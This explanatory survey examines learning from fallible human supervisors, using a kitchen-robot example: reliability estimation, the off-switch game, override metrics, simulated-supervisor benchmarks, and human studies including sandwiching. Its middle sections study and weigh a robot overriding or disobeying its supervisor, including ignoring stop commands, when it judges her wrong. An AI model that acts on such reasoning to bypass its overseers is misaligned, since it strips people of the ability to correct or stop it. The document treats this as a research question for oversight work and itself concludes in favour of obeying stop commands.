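Suppose five people rate the kitchen robot. Three share the babysitter's misconception about glass mugs, while the other two know the household's rule. One cup in ten is a glass mug, and everyone rates the other cups correctly, so the three are right 90% of the time and the two are always right. But the three always win the vote, so an algorithm that measures reliability by agreement with the majority will score them as 100% accurate and the other two as 90% accurate.

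Estimating trust separately for glass mugs makes this worse. Under Guo and colleagues' formulas, if all five people rate each glass mug, the system assigns the wrong shelf a probability of 60% the first time and 98% by the tenth. Its trust is then 0.89 in the three mistaken raters and 0.11 in the other two. The system treats people with a trust below 0.5 as usually wrong, so it counts the two correct answers as further evidence for the wrong shelf. It would ask about that shelf again only 4% of the time.

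Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the raters do better than chance. All five people meet this condition over the whole tray, but only two meet it for glass mugs. Neither paper tested shared misconceptions, because the simulated raters made random errors.

Using the task reward, as Erskine and colleagues do, could help if the reward depends on which shelf is used, but agreement among raters can outweigh that evidence. If the robot's experience favours the lower shelf by 4 to 1 and four raters, each with an estimated accuracy of 90%, all choose the upper one, the combined odds favour the upper shelf by about 1,640 to 1. Including a few glass mugs as test items, with answers supplied by the household, would show which raters are wrong, whereas adding more raters from the same babysitting agency would not.

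### The off-switch game

Even a good estimate of a supervisor's reliability doesn't settle when the robot should obey her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this question using a simple game between a robot and a person who can switch it off. The game has five premises:

1. The robot's goal is to maximise the value of the outcome for the person. It has no separate goal of its own.
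2. The robot has an action in mind but is uncertain of its value to her, U, which may be positive or negative.
3. The robot can act immediately and bypass her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. Switching off is worth 0.
4. If the robot waits, she can let it act or switch it off.
5. Her decision depends on U. If she is perfectly rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

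Under these premises, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because it gives the robot free and accurate information, which can improve a decision but can't make it worse. If she allows the action, it is good for her, and if she switches the robot off, the action would have been bad for her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks both are possible.

The fifth premise is essential because if she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about U from her decision, and waiting would never be better than the best of the other two options. The robot's uncertainty matters as well. If it is certain of U, waiting is best only if she is perfectly rational, because she can only change the outcome by making a mistake.

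### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

Suppose the robot's action is worth +1 with a probability of 0.8 and −2 with a probability of 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average. Deferring to a perfect supervisor is worth 0.8, since she allows every good action and stops every bad one. If she makes the wrong decision at rate *e* in both cases, deferring is worth

$$0.8(1-e) - 0.4e = 0.8 - 1.2e$$

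Deferring is worth more than 0.4 when *e* is below the break-even error rate of one-third. It is worth 0.68 at a 10% error rate and 0.2 at 50%.

The same threshold applies once the supervisor has said "stop". If she errs 10% of the time, the probability that the stopped action was good falls from 80% to 31%, and going ahead would be worth about −1.1 on average. If she errs a third of the time, going ahead is worth 0, the same as stopping. If she errs more often than that, the robot would do better on average to ignore her.

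Blocking good actions reduces the value of deferring more than missing the same share of bad ones. If the supervisor blocks a share *b* of good actions and misses a share *m* of bad ones, deferring is worth 0.8(1 − *b*) − 0.4*m*, which is better than acting immediately when 2*b* + *m* is less than 1. Deferring to a supervisor who approves everything leaves the robot no worse off than acting alone, apart from the delay, but deferring to one who catches every bad action and blocks 60% of the good ones is worse than acting immediately.

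A distracted supervisor may not answer at all, which the game doesn't allow for. Suppose she ignores half of the requests and gets the rest right. If silence counts as permission, deferring is worth 0.6, and if silence counts as refusal, it is worth 0.4. But if the bad outcome is −20 instead of −2, because the robot is carrying a knife, deferring is worth −1.2 if silence counts as permission and still 0.4 if it counts as refusal. The right default depends on how much harm the action could do.

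The knife also changes the break-even rate. Acting immediately is now worth −3.2, so the robot's best alternative to asking is to do nothing. Asking a supervisor who always answers is better than doing nothing only if her error rate is below one in six. A supervisor may therefore be reliable enough to approve the handling of mugs but not knives.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisy-choice model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But a supervisor who isn't looking will miss a serious error as easily as a minor one. Their example of when not to defer is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do, and the toddler couldn't judge whether something was wrong, so offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

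### The case for selective disobedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that gets an order from a person at every step. The robot can follow each order literally, or use all the orders so far to infer what the person wants and act on that. The paper proves that if the person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that makes the best possible inference does better on average than one that always obeys. The proof assumes that one step doesn't affect the next.

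For example, suppose the distracted expert names the wrong shelf for one cup in ten. An obedient robot puts 90% of cups in the right place. A robot that has worked out her rule from earlier orders can approach 100%, but only by disobeying her when she slips. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. Disobedience eventually helped less rational people more, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

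The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues warn that the robot's models of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be wrong, so it may become overconfident and disobey when it should obey. This is the main objection to selective disobedience, because a robot most needs correction when its model is wrong.

In the earlier example, the action has an 80% chance of being good and the supervisor errs 10% of the time, so the robot should defer. If the robot wrongly estimates that chance at 99%, it will defer only to a supervisor who errs less than about 2% of the time. It will therefore bypass this one and get 0.4 on average instead of 0.68.

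A wrong estimate of her reliability has the same effect. If the robot estimates that she errs 40% of the time, it values deferring at 0.32, so again it acts without her. It could easily reach this estimate by checking her feedback against a faulty reward, because it would count her correction as an error whenever she corrected a mistake that the reward scores highly. REPaIR would have this problem too, and might reverse her corrections.

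A sensible order can look irrational to a robot whose model of the supervisor's preferences lacks a relevant feature. Suppose the supervisor tells the robot to leave a cracked mug on the tray, but the robot's model includes only the type of cup. No preference in the model can explain the order, so the robot puts the mug on the shelf. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked a relevant feature were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made robots more obedient, and these robots still did better than one that always obeyed. When it is unclear which features matter, including too many is therefore safer than including too few.

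They also propose a check on the robot's model. If the robot acts on the preferences that make her orders most probable, it should nearly always obey her first order, since there is little evidence against it yet. Frequent disobedience at this stage suggests that the model is missing something and that the robot should become more obedient. This method is also robust to a wrong estimate of how rational she is, but it can't distinguish the babysitter's mistake from a preference.

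### Later work on uncertainty and deference

*The Off-Switch Game* found that a robot has a stronger incentive to defer when it is more uncertain, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain will defer so often that it is of little use. For example, a kitchen robot that asks about every cup saves the household no work, and its requests may tire the supervisor whose judgement it relies on.

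*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person who communicates her preferences to a robot, which uses a learned model to estimate what she wants. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot must be uncertain about her preferences to leave the switch alone, and even that may not be enough. The paper therefore recommends against building AI systems on models that give a single estimate without a measure of uncertainty. It leaves repeated interactions for future work, although a household robot could become overconfident over years of use.

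*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) makes a case for machines that sometimes refuse instructions, arguing that refusal can be a form of cooperation if the agent infers people's preferences through interaction. It also acknowledges that misaligned values can cause irreversible harm when an agent is highly autonomous, and that the agent has to keep adjusting to human values in new situations.

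A robot has the strongest case for disobeying when it has good independent evidence and a mistake is easy to undo. For example, it could reasonably question the babysitter's choice of shelf if the household has told it where glass mugs go. But when stopping is safe, obeying a mistaken stop command only wastes a little time, while ignoring a correct one may injure somebody. Until evaluators have tested the robot's models in the situations where it will work, it should obey every stop command that it can carry out safely.

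### Recording justified and unjustified overrides

An override here means the robot rejects a supervisor's instruction. It is justified if the instruction was wrong by the standard set beforehand and the robot's own action met that standard, and unjustified if the instruction was right. Evaluators should count justified and unjustified overrides separately, because a success rate combines them. Suppose two robots each receive 1,000 instructions, of which 100 are wrong, and every override of a wrong instruction leads to the right result.

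| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions overridden | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Correct instructions overridden | 10 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Tasks completed correctly | 950 | 950 |

Both robots succeed 95% of the time, compared with the 90% they would achieve by obeying. But Robot B ignores four times as many correct instructions. If some of these are commands to stop, Robot B is much more dangerous.

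Evaluators should separately count a third outcome, in which the robot rightly rejects an instruction but then does something else that is also wrong, such as leaving a mug on the floor after refusing to put it on the upper shelf. They should also record the wrong instructions that the robot followed, because otherwise a robot that never overrides anyone will have a perfect record.

Evaluators should record stop commands separately, with the response time for each. If the robot obeys about 300 stop commands without ignoring any, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it ignores fewer than 1%.

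The test must also include correct instructions that conflict with what the robot has learned, such as the order to leave a cracked mug on the tray. Ordinary cups will rarely produce an unjustified override, because the robot and a competent supervisor agree about them. For each override, the evaluator should save the robot's estimate of the supervisor's error rate in that situation and compare it with her measured error rate on seeded cases. If the robot estimates 40% and she is wrong 10% of the time, the robot's model is faulty even if the override was justified.

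## Tests with simulated supervisors

To test how a robot copes with a supervisor who is wrong 10% of the time, an evaluator needs a simulated supervisor, because people can't make mistakes at a chosen rate. This program calculates the right answer from a known reward function, then gives the wrong one as often as the researcher wants. The same reward function provides the reference outcome for grading the trained agent. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref* that researchers have no such access to the reward a real person has in mind.

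Programs are also much faster than people. PEBBLE, one of the algorithms in *B-Pref*, was allowed 10,000 or 20,000 comparisons per run on robot-arm tasks. At four seconds each, a typical time for Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 10,000 comparisons would take a person about 11 hours. Ten runs with each of six kinds of supervisor would take about 670 hours, for one algorithm on one task. A program can also repeat a test exactly, which a person can't do because what she learned in the first run affects the second.

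### The supervisors in B-Pref

B-Pref is a benchmark for agents that learn from comparisons. Its ideal supervisor always prefers the clip with the higher total true reward, and five others each differ from it in one way. The program calculates a weighted total for each clip:

$$V_A = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^A$$

Here H is the number of steps in a clip, r is the true reward at each step, and a γ below 1 gives earlier steps less weight than later ones. The program then puts these weighted totals into the noisy-choice formula, with reliability number β, to choose between the clips. The ideal supervisor has a γ of 1 and an infinite β. In the table, R_A and R_B are the clips' unweighted totals.

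| Change to the ideal supervisor | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice | Prefers A with the probability in the noisy-choice formula | β = 1 |
| Greater weight on recent events | Prefers the clip with the higher weighted total | γ = 0.9 |
| Skipped queries | Gives no answer if R_A and R_B are both below δ_skip | δ_skip = 10% of the policy's average reward over the same number of steps |
| Ties | Calls the clips equal if R_A and R_B are less than δ_equal apart | δ_equal = the same 10% |
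| Flipped answers | Reverses the right answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |

A γ of 0.9 gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip 65% of the weight. The thresholds for skipping and ties rise as the agent improves. Flipping gives a 10% error rate on every task, but the error rate for noisy choice depends on how far apart the clips' rewards are, so the same β can simulate a careful supervisor on one task and a careless one on another.

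Lee and colleagues used four simulated tasks: walking on two legs (Walker), walking on four legs (Quadruped), pressing a button with a robot arm, and sweeping an object into a hole with a robot arm. They compared two algorithms and gave neither any information about the kind of error. PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer way of training the policy. PEBBLE has the agent practise varied movements before it gets any feedback, and recalculates the reward for all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. They scored the walking tasks by dividing the agent's reward by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and the robot-arm tasks by success rate.

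PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks. Both did fairly well when the answers were correct, even if the supervisor skipped some pairs or called them equal. On Quadruped, skipping and ties led to better results than a definite answer for every pair. But both often did badly with noisy choices and flipped answers. Lee and colleagues also added Christiano and colleagues' correction for random answers to PEBBLE on Walker, but it made little difference.

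PEBBLE learned more on Quadruped from pairs its reward model was uncertain about than from random pairs, even though more of the uncertain pairs were ties. A person may also find these pairs hard and make more mistakes on them. A test can't show the effect of such mistakes if its simulated supervisor flips answers at the same rate on every pair.

### How performance falls as errors increase

*RIME* (2024), which introduces an algorithm for filtering out wrong comparisons, reports PEBBLE's results at three rates of flipped answers. The walking scores are out of 1,000, and each figure is an average of five runs.

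| Task | Comparisons | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 93.1% success | 21.6% success | 17.8% success |

On the button task, nearly all of the drop in success happens as the error rate rises from 10% to 20%. A straight line between the results at 10% and 30% would predict 55% success at 20%, but the actual figure was 22%. Results also varied widely between runs. On Walker with 20% errors, the standard deviation was 252, about half the mean.

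Doubling the number of comparisons helped PEBBLE only slightly, even though random errors should cancel out with enough feedback. On Quadruped and the button task, the extra comparisons made a negligible difference at error rates of 20% or more. One possible reason is that neural networks can memorise wrong labels instead of averaging them out, a problem that *CANOR COACH* (Li, 2024) describes.

Li studied ratings instead of comparisons, using a neural-network version of COACH. A program reversed 10% to 40% of the ratings on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, finding a key to open a door, and landing a spacecraft. With unlimited ratings, the agent learned to balance the pole even when 40% of them were wrong, though slowly. With a limit of 1,000 ratings, it did much worse and sometimes lost skills it had learned.

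### Filtering out wrong feedback

Li's remedy was a classifier trained on a small set of situations with known answers to predict the right rating. The software compares the classifier's predictions with the supervisor's ratings and discards the ratings that match least, removing 30% of them if 30% are wrong.

On the pole task with 30% errors, a classifier trained on 25 situations hardly helped. With 30 or 35 situations, up to 80% or 85% of the remaining ratings were correct, but this share fell as the agent reached situations unlike those in the training set. When Li let the classifier keep learning from the ratings it accepted, 25 situations were enough, and the share of correct ratings rose to about 95%.

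The landing task was harder. With 30% errors, the agent learned nothing when the classifier kept updating itself, because wrong ratings also got into the classifier's training. Reversing some of the rejected ratings, instead of discarding them all, solved the problem at 20% and 30% errors but not at 40%.

The method also needs correct answers to start from. When the initial set also contained errors, the best version still worked on the pole task at error rates of 10% and 20%, but at 30% it did no better than learning without a filter.

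The filter also needs the error rate as an input. Li tried to estimate it by counting contradictions between ratings of similar situations. When the true rate was 40%, the estimate was 38% with 5,000 ratings but only 28% with 500. This method would also miss consistent errors like the babysitter's.

### Errors that depend on the situation

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested filtering on errors that are more likely for some pairs of clips than for others. If T is the probability that an ideal supervisor prefers clip A, and N is the probability of an error on this pair, the simulated supervisor prefers A with probability

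$$T(1-N) + (1-T)N$$

When N is constant, the flips are random. The researchers also made N depend on the pair. In one version, errors are more likely when the clips are similar. In another, the likelihood of an error depends on how much the clips differ in the force the robot applies at its joints. In a third, the program gives the wrong answer on the pairs the reward model is least certain about, up to a chosen share of all pairs.

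RIME was tested on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks with supervisor error rates of 10% to 40%. It is designed to filter out random errors, and some kinds of situation-dependent error made it much less effective. In most settings, an algorithm with no filter did better. On Walker, however, RIME handled one situation-dependent kind, errors linked to joint forces, better than random errors.

The version based on the reward model's uncertainty is a particularly harsh test. A person who can't tell two clips apart will guess and be right half the time, but this program is wrong every time. A person would have to find 80% of pairs indistinguishable to get 40% wrong by guessing. The errors also fall on the kind of pairs that PEBBLE learned the most from in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

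Li and colleagues also used language models as supervisors and found that the models' errors resembled the programmed ones. They suggest that such errors realistically simulate human ones, but a similarity between two kinds of software is not evidence of how people err.

### Late and missing feedback

All these programs answer immediately, but *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) simulated a supervisor who responds late, misses some actions and eventually leaves. The agents had to find their way through a small maze or collect and deliver a taxi passenger. The program praised an agent for moving closer to its goal and criticised it otherwise. In the tests with delays, feedback came at once 30% of the time, one step late 60% and two steps late 10%. In some tests, feedback stopped for good after 30 attempts at the task.

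The researchers compared four algorithms over 30 runs. DQN learns from the task reward alone, so it is the baseline without a supervisor. A second version of DQN adds each piece of feedback to the reward. Deep TAMER learns from feedback alone. DQN-TAMER learns to predict the reward and the feedback separately, then adds the two predictions to choose an action.

In the maze, adding feedback to the reward helped when there was no delay. With delays, this version did no better than plain DQN. 70% of the feedback arrived after the agent had taken another action, so that later action got the credit or blame. Deep TAMER and DQN-TAMER avoid this by applying each piece of feedback to several recent actions. Deep TAMER was hurt most by rarer feedback and stopped improving after the supervisor left. DQN-TAMER kept improving and did better than the other three.

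DQN-TAMER is robust partly because it gradually stops using its supervisor's feedback. The weight it gives to predicted feedback halves about every 6,900 steps, whether or not the feedback is good. This is reasonable in a maze with a correct task reward, but it would be dangerous in a robot that relied on feedback to learn when to stop.

The simulated omissions are also more evenly spread than real ones. A program that independently drops half of its feedback will miss all ten actions in a given run only about once in 1,000 times, but a person who answers the phone can easily miss ten in a row, including a harmful one, such as breaking a glass.

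### Designing a simulated test

Evaluators should choose the kinds and rates of error before seeing any results, preferably based on measurements of real supervisors. Otherwise a developer can keep adjusting the simulated supervisor until the algorithm looks good. The developer should also tune the algorithm on different error settings from those in the final test, since a filter given the exact error rate has an advantage it won't have in real use.

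Testing one error at a time, as Lee and colleagues did, shows which errors matter. But errors can be worse in combination. An agent might cope with late feedback or wrong feedback, but not with feedback that is both. Testing every combination is rarely practical. Five kinds of error at five levels each, including none, give 3,125 combinations, which would need 31,250 runs if each were tested ten times. An evaluator can instead test combinations of errors that are most likely to occur together, such as the slower responses, extra omissions and stricter threshold of a tired supervisor.

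Evaluators should also vary when and where errors occur. For example, they could simulate the distracted expert, the babysitter, and a third supervisor whose error rate rises steadily from 2% to 18%. All three misjudge about 10% of cups overall, so any difference between the trained robots is due to where or when the errors occurred.

Every test also needs a baseline without a supervisor. Lee and colleagues' comparison with an agent trained on the true reward measures how much the agent loses by learning from feedback, but not whether the feedback helped. Plain DQN is the missing baseline in Arakawa and colleagues' experiments, as is the reward-only agent in the simulated tests of REPaIR. If an algorithm learns only from comparisons, the baseline can be its policy before any feedback. PEBBLE's score of 125 on Quadruped is hard to interpret without the robot's score before feedback.

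The degradation curve should start at an error rate of zero and continue past the highest rate measured in people, with extra points wherever performance drops sharply. It should also show individual runs, because someone deciding whether to put a robot in a kitchen needs to know how badly the worst ones perform. Lee and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. This makes comparisons between algorithms more stable, but the score is the same whether the two worst agents out of ten are slightly below average or fail completely.

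### From simulated supervisors to people

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 were tested with people other than the researchers themselves. It credits this finding to a review in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024). Muslimani and Taylor argue that tests with real people are essential, and cite work by Metcalf and others that found that results with simulated feedback differed from results with human feedback.

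Kharyal and colleagues compared simulated and human feedback for their algorithm, R4, which learns from ratings on a scale with several levels. It takes one clip from each level, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and adjusts the reward model until this ranking matches the ratings. The simulated ratings came directly from the true reward, without errors. The human ratings came from eight people, of whom seven rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target (Reacher) and six rated clips of a hopping robot. The researchers trained agents on 100 ratings from each person.

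On Reacher, agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones, even though participants used between 4 and 12 rating levels and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. The paper's analysis of noisy ratings suggests that this did little harm because R4 fits the average rating, so it can still learn the right order if better clips get higher ratings on average. It would fail if people consistently rated worse clips above better ones.

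On Reacher, R4 also did better than RbRL, an earlier rating-based algorithm, with both simulated and human ratings. With human ratings, the average final scores were −27.7 for R4 and −44.6 for RbRL, where higher is better (p = 0.005). So in this case the simulation predicted which algorithm would do better with people.

A study this small can't easily show whether simulated ratings can stand in for human ones. R4's scores with human ratings had a standard deviation of 6.7, which for seven people means a margin of error of at least six points on the average. That margin is small enough to detect a 17-point difference between algorithms, but too large to establish that human and simulated ratings give results within a few points of each other.

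The eight participants were also unlikely to represent supervisors in general. Seven had expertise in computing, mostly in AI. The participants read a description of good and bad behaviour and practised first, and they could replay clips or skip any they were unsure about.

The simulated ratings contained no errors, so the comparison also couldn't show whether a model of human error predicts how agents will learn from people. To test that, researchers could measure one group's errors on seeded cases and build a simulated supervisor that makes the same errors. They could then train some agents with the simulated supervisor and others with a new group of people. If both sets of agents fail in the same situations and at similar rates, the model is useful for that task and that kind of supervisor.

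Until then, simulated tests are better at ruling out claims of robustness than at establishing them. PEBBLE's 22% success rate on the button task refutes the claim that it tolerates 20% random errors on every task, whatever real supervisors are like. But an algorithm that fails with a simulated supervisor may still work with people. In Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments, people trained agents slightly better than the simulated teacher did.

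An algorithm that passes a test with a simulated supervisor has handled only the errors programmed into that supervisor. The test can't show how often people make those errors, what other errors they make, or how their feedback changes as they watch the agent learn. For example, a program can simulate the babysitter's misconception about glass mugs, but only a test with real babysitters can show how common it is.

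## Tests with human supervisors

Tests with human supervisors need participants who resemble the people who will supervise the robot in practice, but researchers have rarely recruited such participants. Of the 45 papers that Muslimani and Taylor reviewed, only about nine tested an algorithm with non-experts.

An experimenter can't set a person's error rate, but can change conditions likely to affect it, for example by giving people a second task or different instructions.

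### Supervisors with a second task

In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) asked 12 people to teach a robot arm to sort four cups by colour while they copied lists of eight-letter words by hand at a separate table. Most had little experience with robots.

The robot learned from buttons marked "good" and "bad" through policy shaping, the method behind Advise. With AMPS, an earlier algorithm, the robot explores more when the supervisor is watching, choosing with equal probability between actions she has never seen and actions she has approved. When she is away, it keeps to approved actions if it has any. The supervisor decides when to come over.

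Active AMPS lets the robot ask for her, if two conditions hold:

1. A set number of actions has passed since its last request.
2. No action in the present situation has received more praise than criticism, so the robot knows of nothing there that she approves of.

The researchers compared both algorithms with a third version, in which the robot asked at fixed intervals.

| Average per person | Supervisor decides when to watch (AMPS) | Robot asks at fixed intervals | Robot asks when unsure (Active AMPS) |
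|---|---|---|---|
| Robot actions that got feedback, out of 12 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Words copied | 76.8 | 120.2 | 136.3 |

People copied 77.5% more words with Active AMPS than with AMPS and gave 48.5% less feedback. Most of the extra words came from having the robot call people at all, since calls at fixed intervals accounted for 43 of the 60. When the robot chose when to call, people copied only 13.4% more words than with fixed intervals and gave 25% less feedback.

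The study is much weaker evidence about how well the robot learned. Each condition lasted 12 robot actions, or about 15 minutes, and began with what the robot had learned from the same 47 earlier actions. The researchers then continued the learning in simulation without feedback and found no significant difference between the three versions, but 12 actions had given them little chance to differ. In a longer simulation with a program that always gave correct feedback, Active AMPS learned faster than the fixed-interval version and needed feedback on about 19 actions instead of 185.

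Everyone copied words in every condition, so the experiment compares ways of dividing a busy person's time but can't show how much harm the distraction did. The researchers counted how often people gave feedback but not how often it was right. The robot's test for attention was also crude. Participants wore a red jacket, and a camera checked for anything red in front of the sorting table.

The rule for when to ask can fail if supervisors make mistakes. In this study, the robot stopped asking about a situation once it had received one more approval than criticism. If the babysitter's first verdict on a glass mug is a mistaken approval, the robot will stop asking her about that situation and will repeat the approved action when it is alone. Requiring more approvals would help only if her mistakes were random.

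### Supervisors with different backgrounds and abilities

Muslimani and Taylor compared supervisors with and without a background in computing. Their 16 participants trained simulated agents to swing either a pendulum or a pole on a moving cart upright. Seven people did the first task and 12 did the second, including three who did both. For each agent, participants compared 40 or 48 pairs of two-second clips.

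Each person trained one agent with PEBBLE and one with the paper's own method, which first trains the reward model to give random movements a low reward. The table shows the second method's results with 95% confidence intervals. Total score is the area under the learning curve, so agents that learn quickly score higher.

| Task and measure | No computing background | Computing background | p-value |
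|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, total score during training | 8,258 ± 1,898 | 10,208 ± 2,311 | 0.18 |
| Cart, final score | 649 ± 35 | 614 ± 115 | 0.69 |
| Pendulum, total score during training | 7,678 ± 3,541 | 10,189 ± 3,859 | 0.26 |
| Pendulum, final score | 328 ± 408 | 642 ± 238 | 0.23 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, which the paper calls encouraging for use by non-experts. But a non-significant result can be compatible with a large difference as well as with none. On the pendulum, the computing group's final score was 314 points higher. Combining the two intervals gives a rough range for the true difference, from 158 points in favour of the other group to 786 in favour of the computing group, which is more than twice the other group's average score.

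The range is so wide because only three of the 16 participants had no computing background. Even if all three did the cart task, along with nine others, the true difference would have to be about two standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the same probability would take about 64 people in each group.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of a computing background from that of education. On the pendulum, the paper's figures for people with and without a degree are almost identical to those for people with and without a computing background, so both comparisons probably split the participants in the same way. Their p-values, 0.258 and 0.742, add up to 1, as they would if the tests were one-sided and in opposite directions. A one-sided test can miss a difference in the direction it doesn't test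 for.

A computing background isn't the same as skill at judging pendulums. All the participants read advice on what good behaviour looks like and watched examples before they started. To find out whether skill matters, an evaluator should measure each person's error rate on seeded cases and compare it with how well that person's agent performs.

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this by measuring people's abilities. Fifty adults with no training in the tasks took six short tests, including mentally rotating shapes, predicting a moving ball's path and reacting quickly to a colour change. They then supervised agents in a bowling game and two maze games. They rated each agent continuously for ten minutes by moving a mouse over a scale, and the software added their ratings to the game's own reward. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to imitate the ratings, and it then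 took over from the person for another ten minutes.

Agents trained by the 15 people with the highest test scores did better than the average across all 50 trainers. Since the 50 include those 15, the gap between the top 15 and the other 35 must be about 1.4 times as large. Untrained people were still useful overall. In both maze games, the average agent with a human trainer did much better than one that learned from the game's reward alone, though in bowling there was little difference.

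It is unclear how closely supervisors' ability is related to agents' performance. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001, but it gives the correlation coefficient as 7.522, and a correlation can't exceed 1. The two tests of mentally manipulating shapes best predicted agents' overall performance. But six tests and three games give 18 possible relationships, and about one would look significant by chance even if ability made no difference.

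Some of the effect may be due to the software. GUIDE uses the same feedback delay for every trainer, one second in the maze games and two in bowling. The researchers chose these delays after testing the system on themselves. In hide-and-seek, trainers' reaction times were related to their agents' scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quick feedback is more likely to match the right action. If so, measuring each trainer's delay beforehand and adjusting the software to match could help slow trainers.

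### Time on task

Neither GUIDE nor the two studies before it varied how long people supervised. GUIDE's ten-minute sessions and the 15-minute rounds with the cup-sorting robot are too short to show the full decline that vigilance researchers have measured. Muslimani and Taylor's participants worked for 60 to 90 minutes, which is long enough to tire, but the paper doesn't compare their early judgements with their late ones.

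That comparison would be hard to interpret in an ordinary training session because the agent also changes, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

An experimenter can avoid this by recording clips in advance and showing them in random order. Suppose each supervisor compares clips for two hours. One copy of the agent learns from her judgements in the first half-hour, and another learns from the same number of judgements from the last half-hour. If the second copy does worse, the clips did not cause the difference.

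People may get better at the task as they tire, so practice could hide the effect of tiredness. To separate the two, a second group could take a long break before the last half-hour. The break should restore their alertness but leave most of what they have learned, so the difference between the groups at the end would mainly reflect tiredness. This design works for comparisons and ratings. Testing takeovers also requires a live robot, whose policy the experimenter has to keep fixed throughout the session.

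### Teaching people what the algorithm assumes

Suppose one clip shows the kitchen robot lifting a glass by its rim and, by luck, getting it to the shelf. In another, the robot grips the glass firmly, but the clip ends before the glass reaches the shelf. The first clip contains more reward, although the robot makes better decisions in the second. Christiano and colleagues used a formula that assumes people prefer the clip with more reward. If a supervisor sensibly prefers the second clip, the algorithm will infer that holding a glass is worth more than putting it away.

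Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to close this gap by changing how people judge. Participants learned a simple delivery game and how many points everything in it was worth, then compared pairs of short paths. Some groups got help or instructions that encouraged them to judge each path by its total reward. Others were encouraged in the same way to judge by regret, which is how far a path's decisions fall short of the best ones available. Control groups got no such help or instructions. The table shows whether people's judgements moved significantly towards the intended measure.

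| What the researchers changed | People per group | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the measure beside each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Displaying the measure requires knowing the true reward, and anyone who knows it has little need for human feedback. The other three methods could work in practice. Rewording the question takes the least effort. It replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either immediate outcomes or good decision-making. But its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random events, a question intended to move people towards a third measure significantly moved them towards regret instead.

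Judgements that fit the algorithm's assumptions didn't always produce better agents. When people learned to calculate total reward and then judged paths in the same game, their judgements fitted those assumptions better than the control group's, but agents trained on them did comparatively badly. When people learned about regret in one game and judged paths in another, their judgements fitted no better, yet agents trained on them reached near-optimal performance more often.

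Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret lessons did not carry over because calculating regret and then learning a new game tired participants. Participants taught about regret reported more trouble focusing than those taught about total reward. But the control group's judgements were already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement. The researchers did not vary the length or difficulty of the lessons, so the tiredness explanation is untested.

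Lessons like these teach people how to express what they want. They wouldn't help the babysitter, who could learn to calculate total reward perfectly and still count a glass mug on the upper shelf as a success.

### Non-expert supervisors and expert answers

The delivery game has a known reward, so the researchers could grade any agent exactly. There is no comparable formula for grading a language model's legal advice. Sandwiching is a way to test supervision in cases like this. Researchers choose a subject in which the model performs better than the supervisors but worse than available experts. The supervisors must judge the model's work without consulting the experts, whose answers then serve as the reference outcome.

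*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) credits the proposal to Cotra in 2021 and describes an early test by Bowman and others in 2022. In that test, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. This looked promising because it suggested that people could benefit from a model's knowledge and still catch its mistakes.

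Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People may have done well partly by simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest.

Suppose a supervisor knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, so she scores 47.5% alone. The model scores 70%, both on the questions she knows and on the ones she doesn't. If she answers what she knows and copies the model on the rest, she scores 30% + 70% × 70% = 79%. This is higher than either scores alone, even though she detects none of the model's mistakes on the questions she can't answer herself. If the model correctly answers every question she knows the answer to, her score is no higher than the model's.

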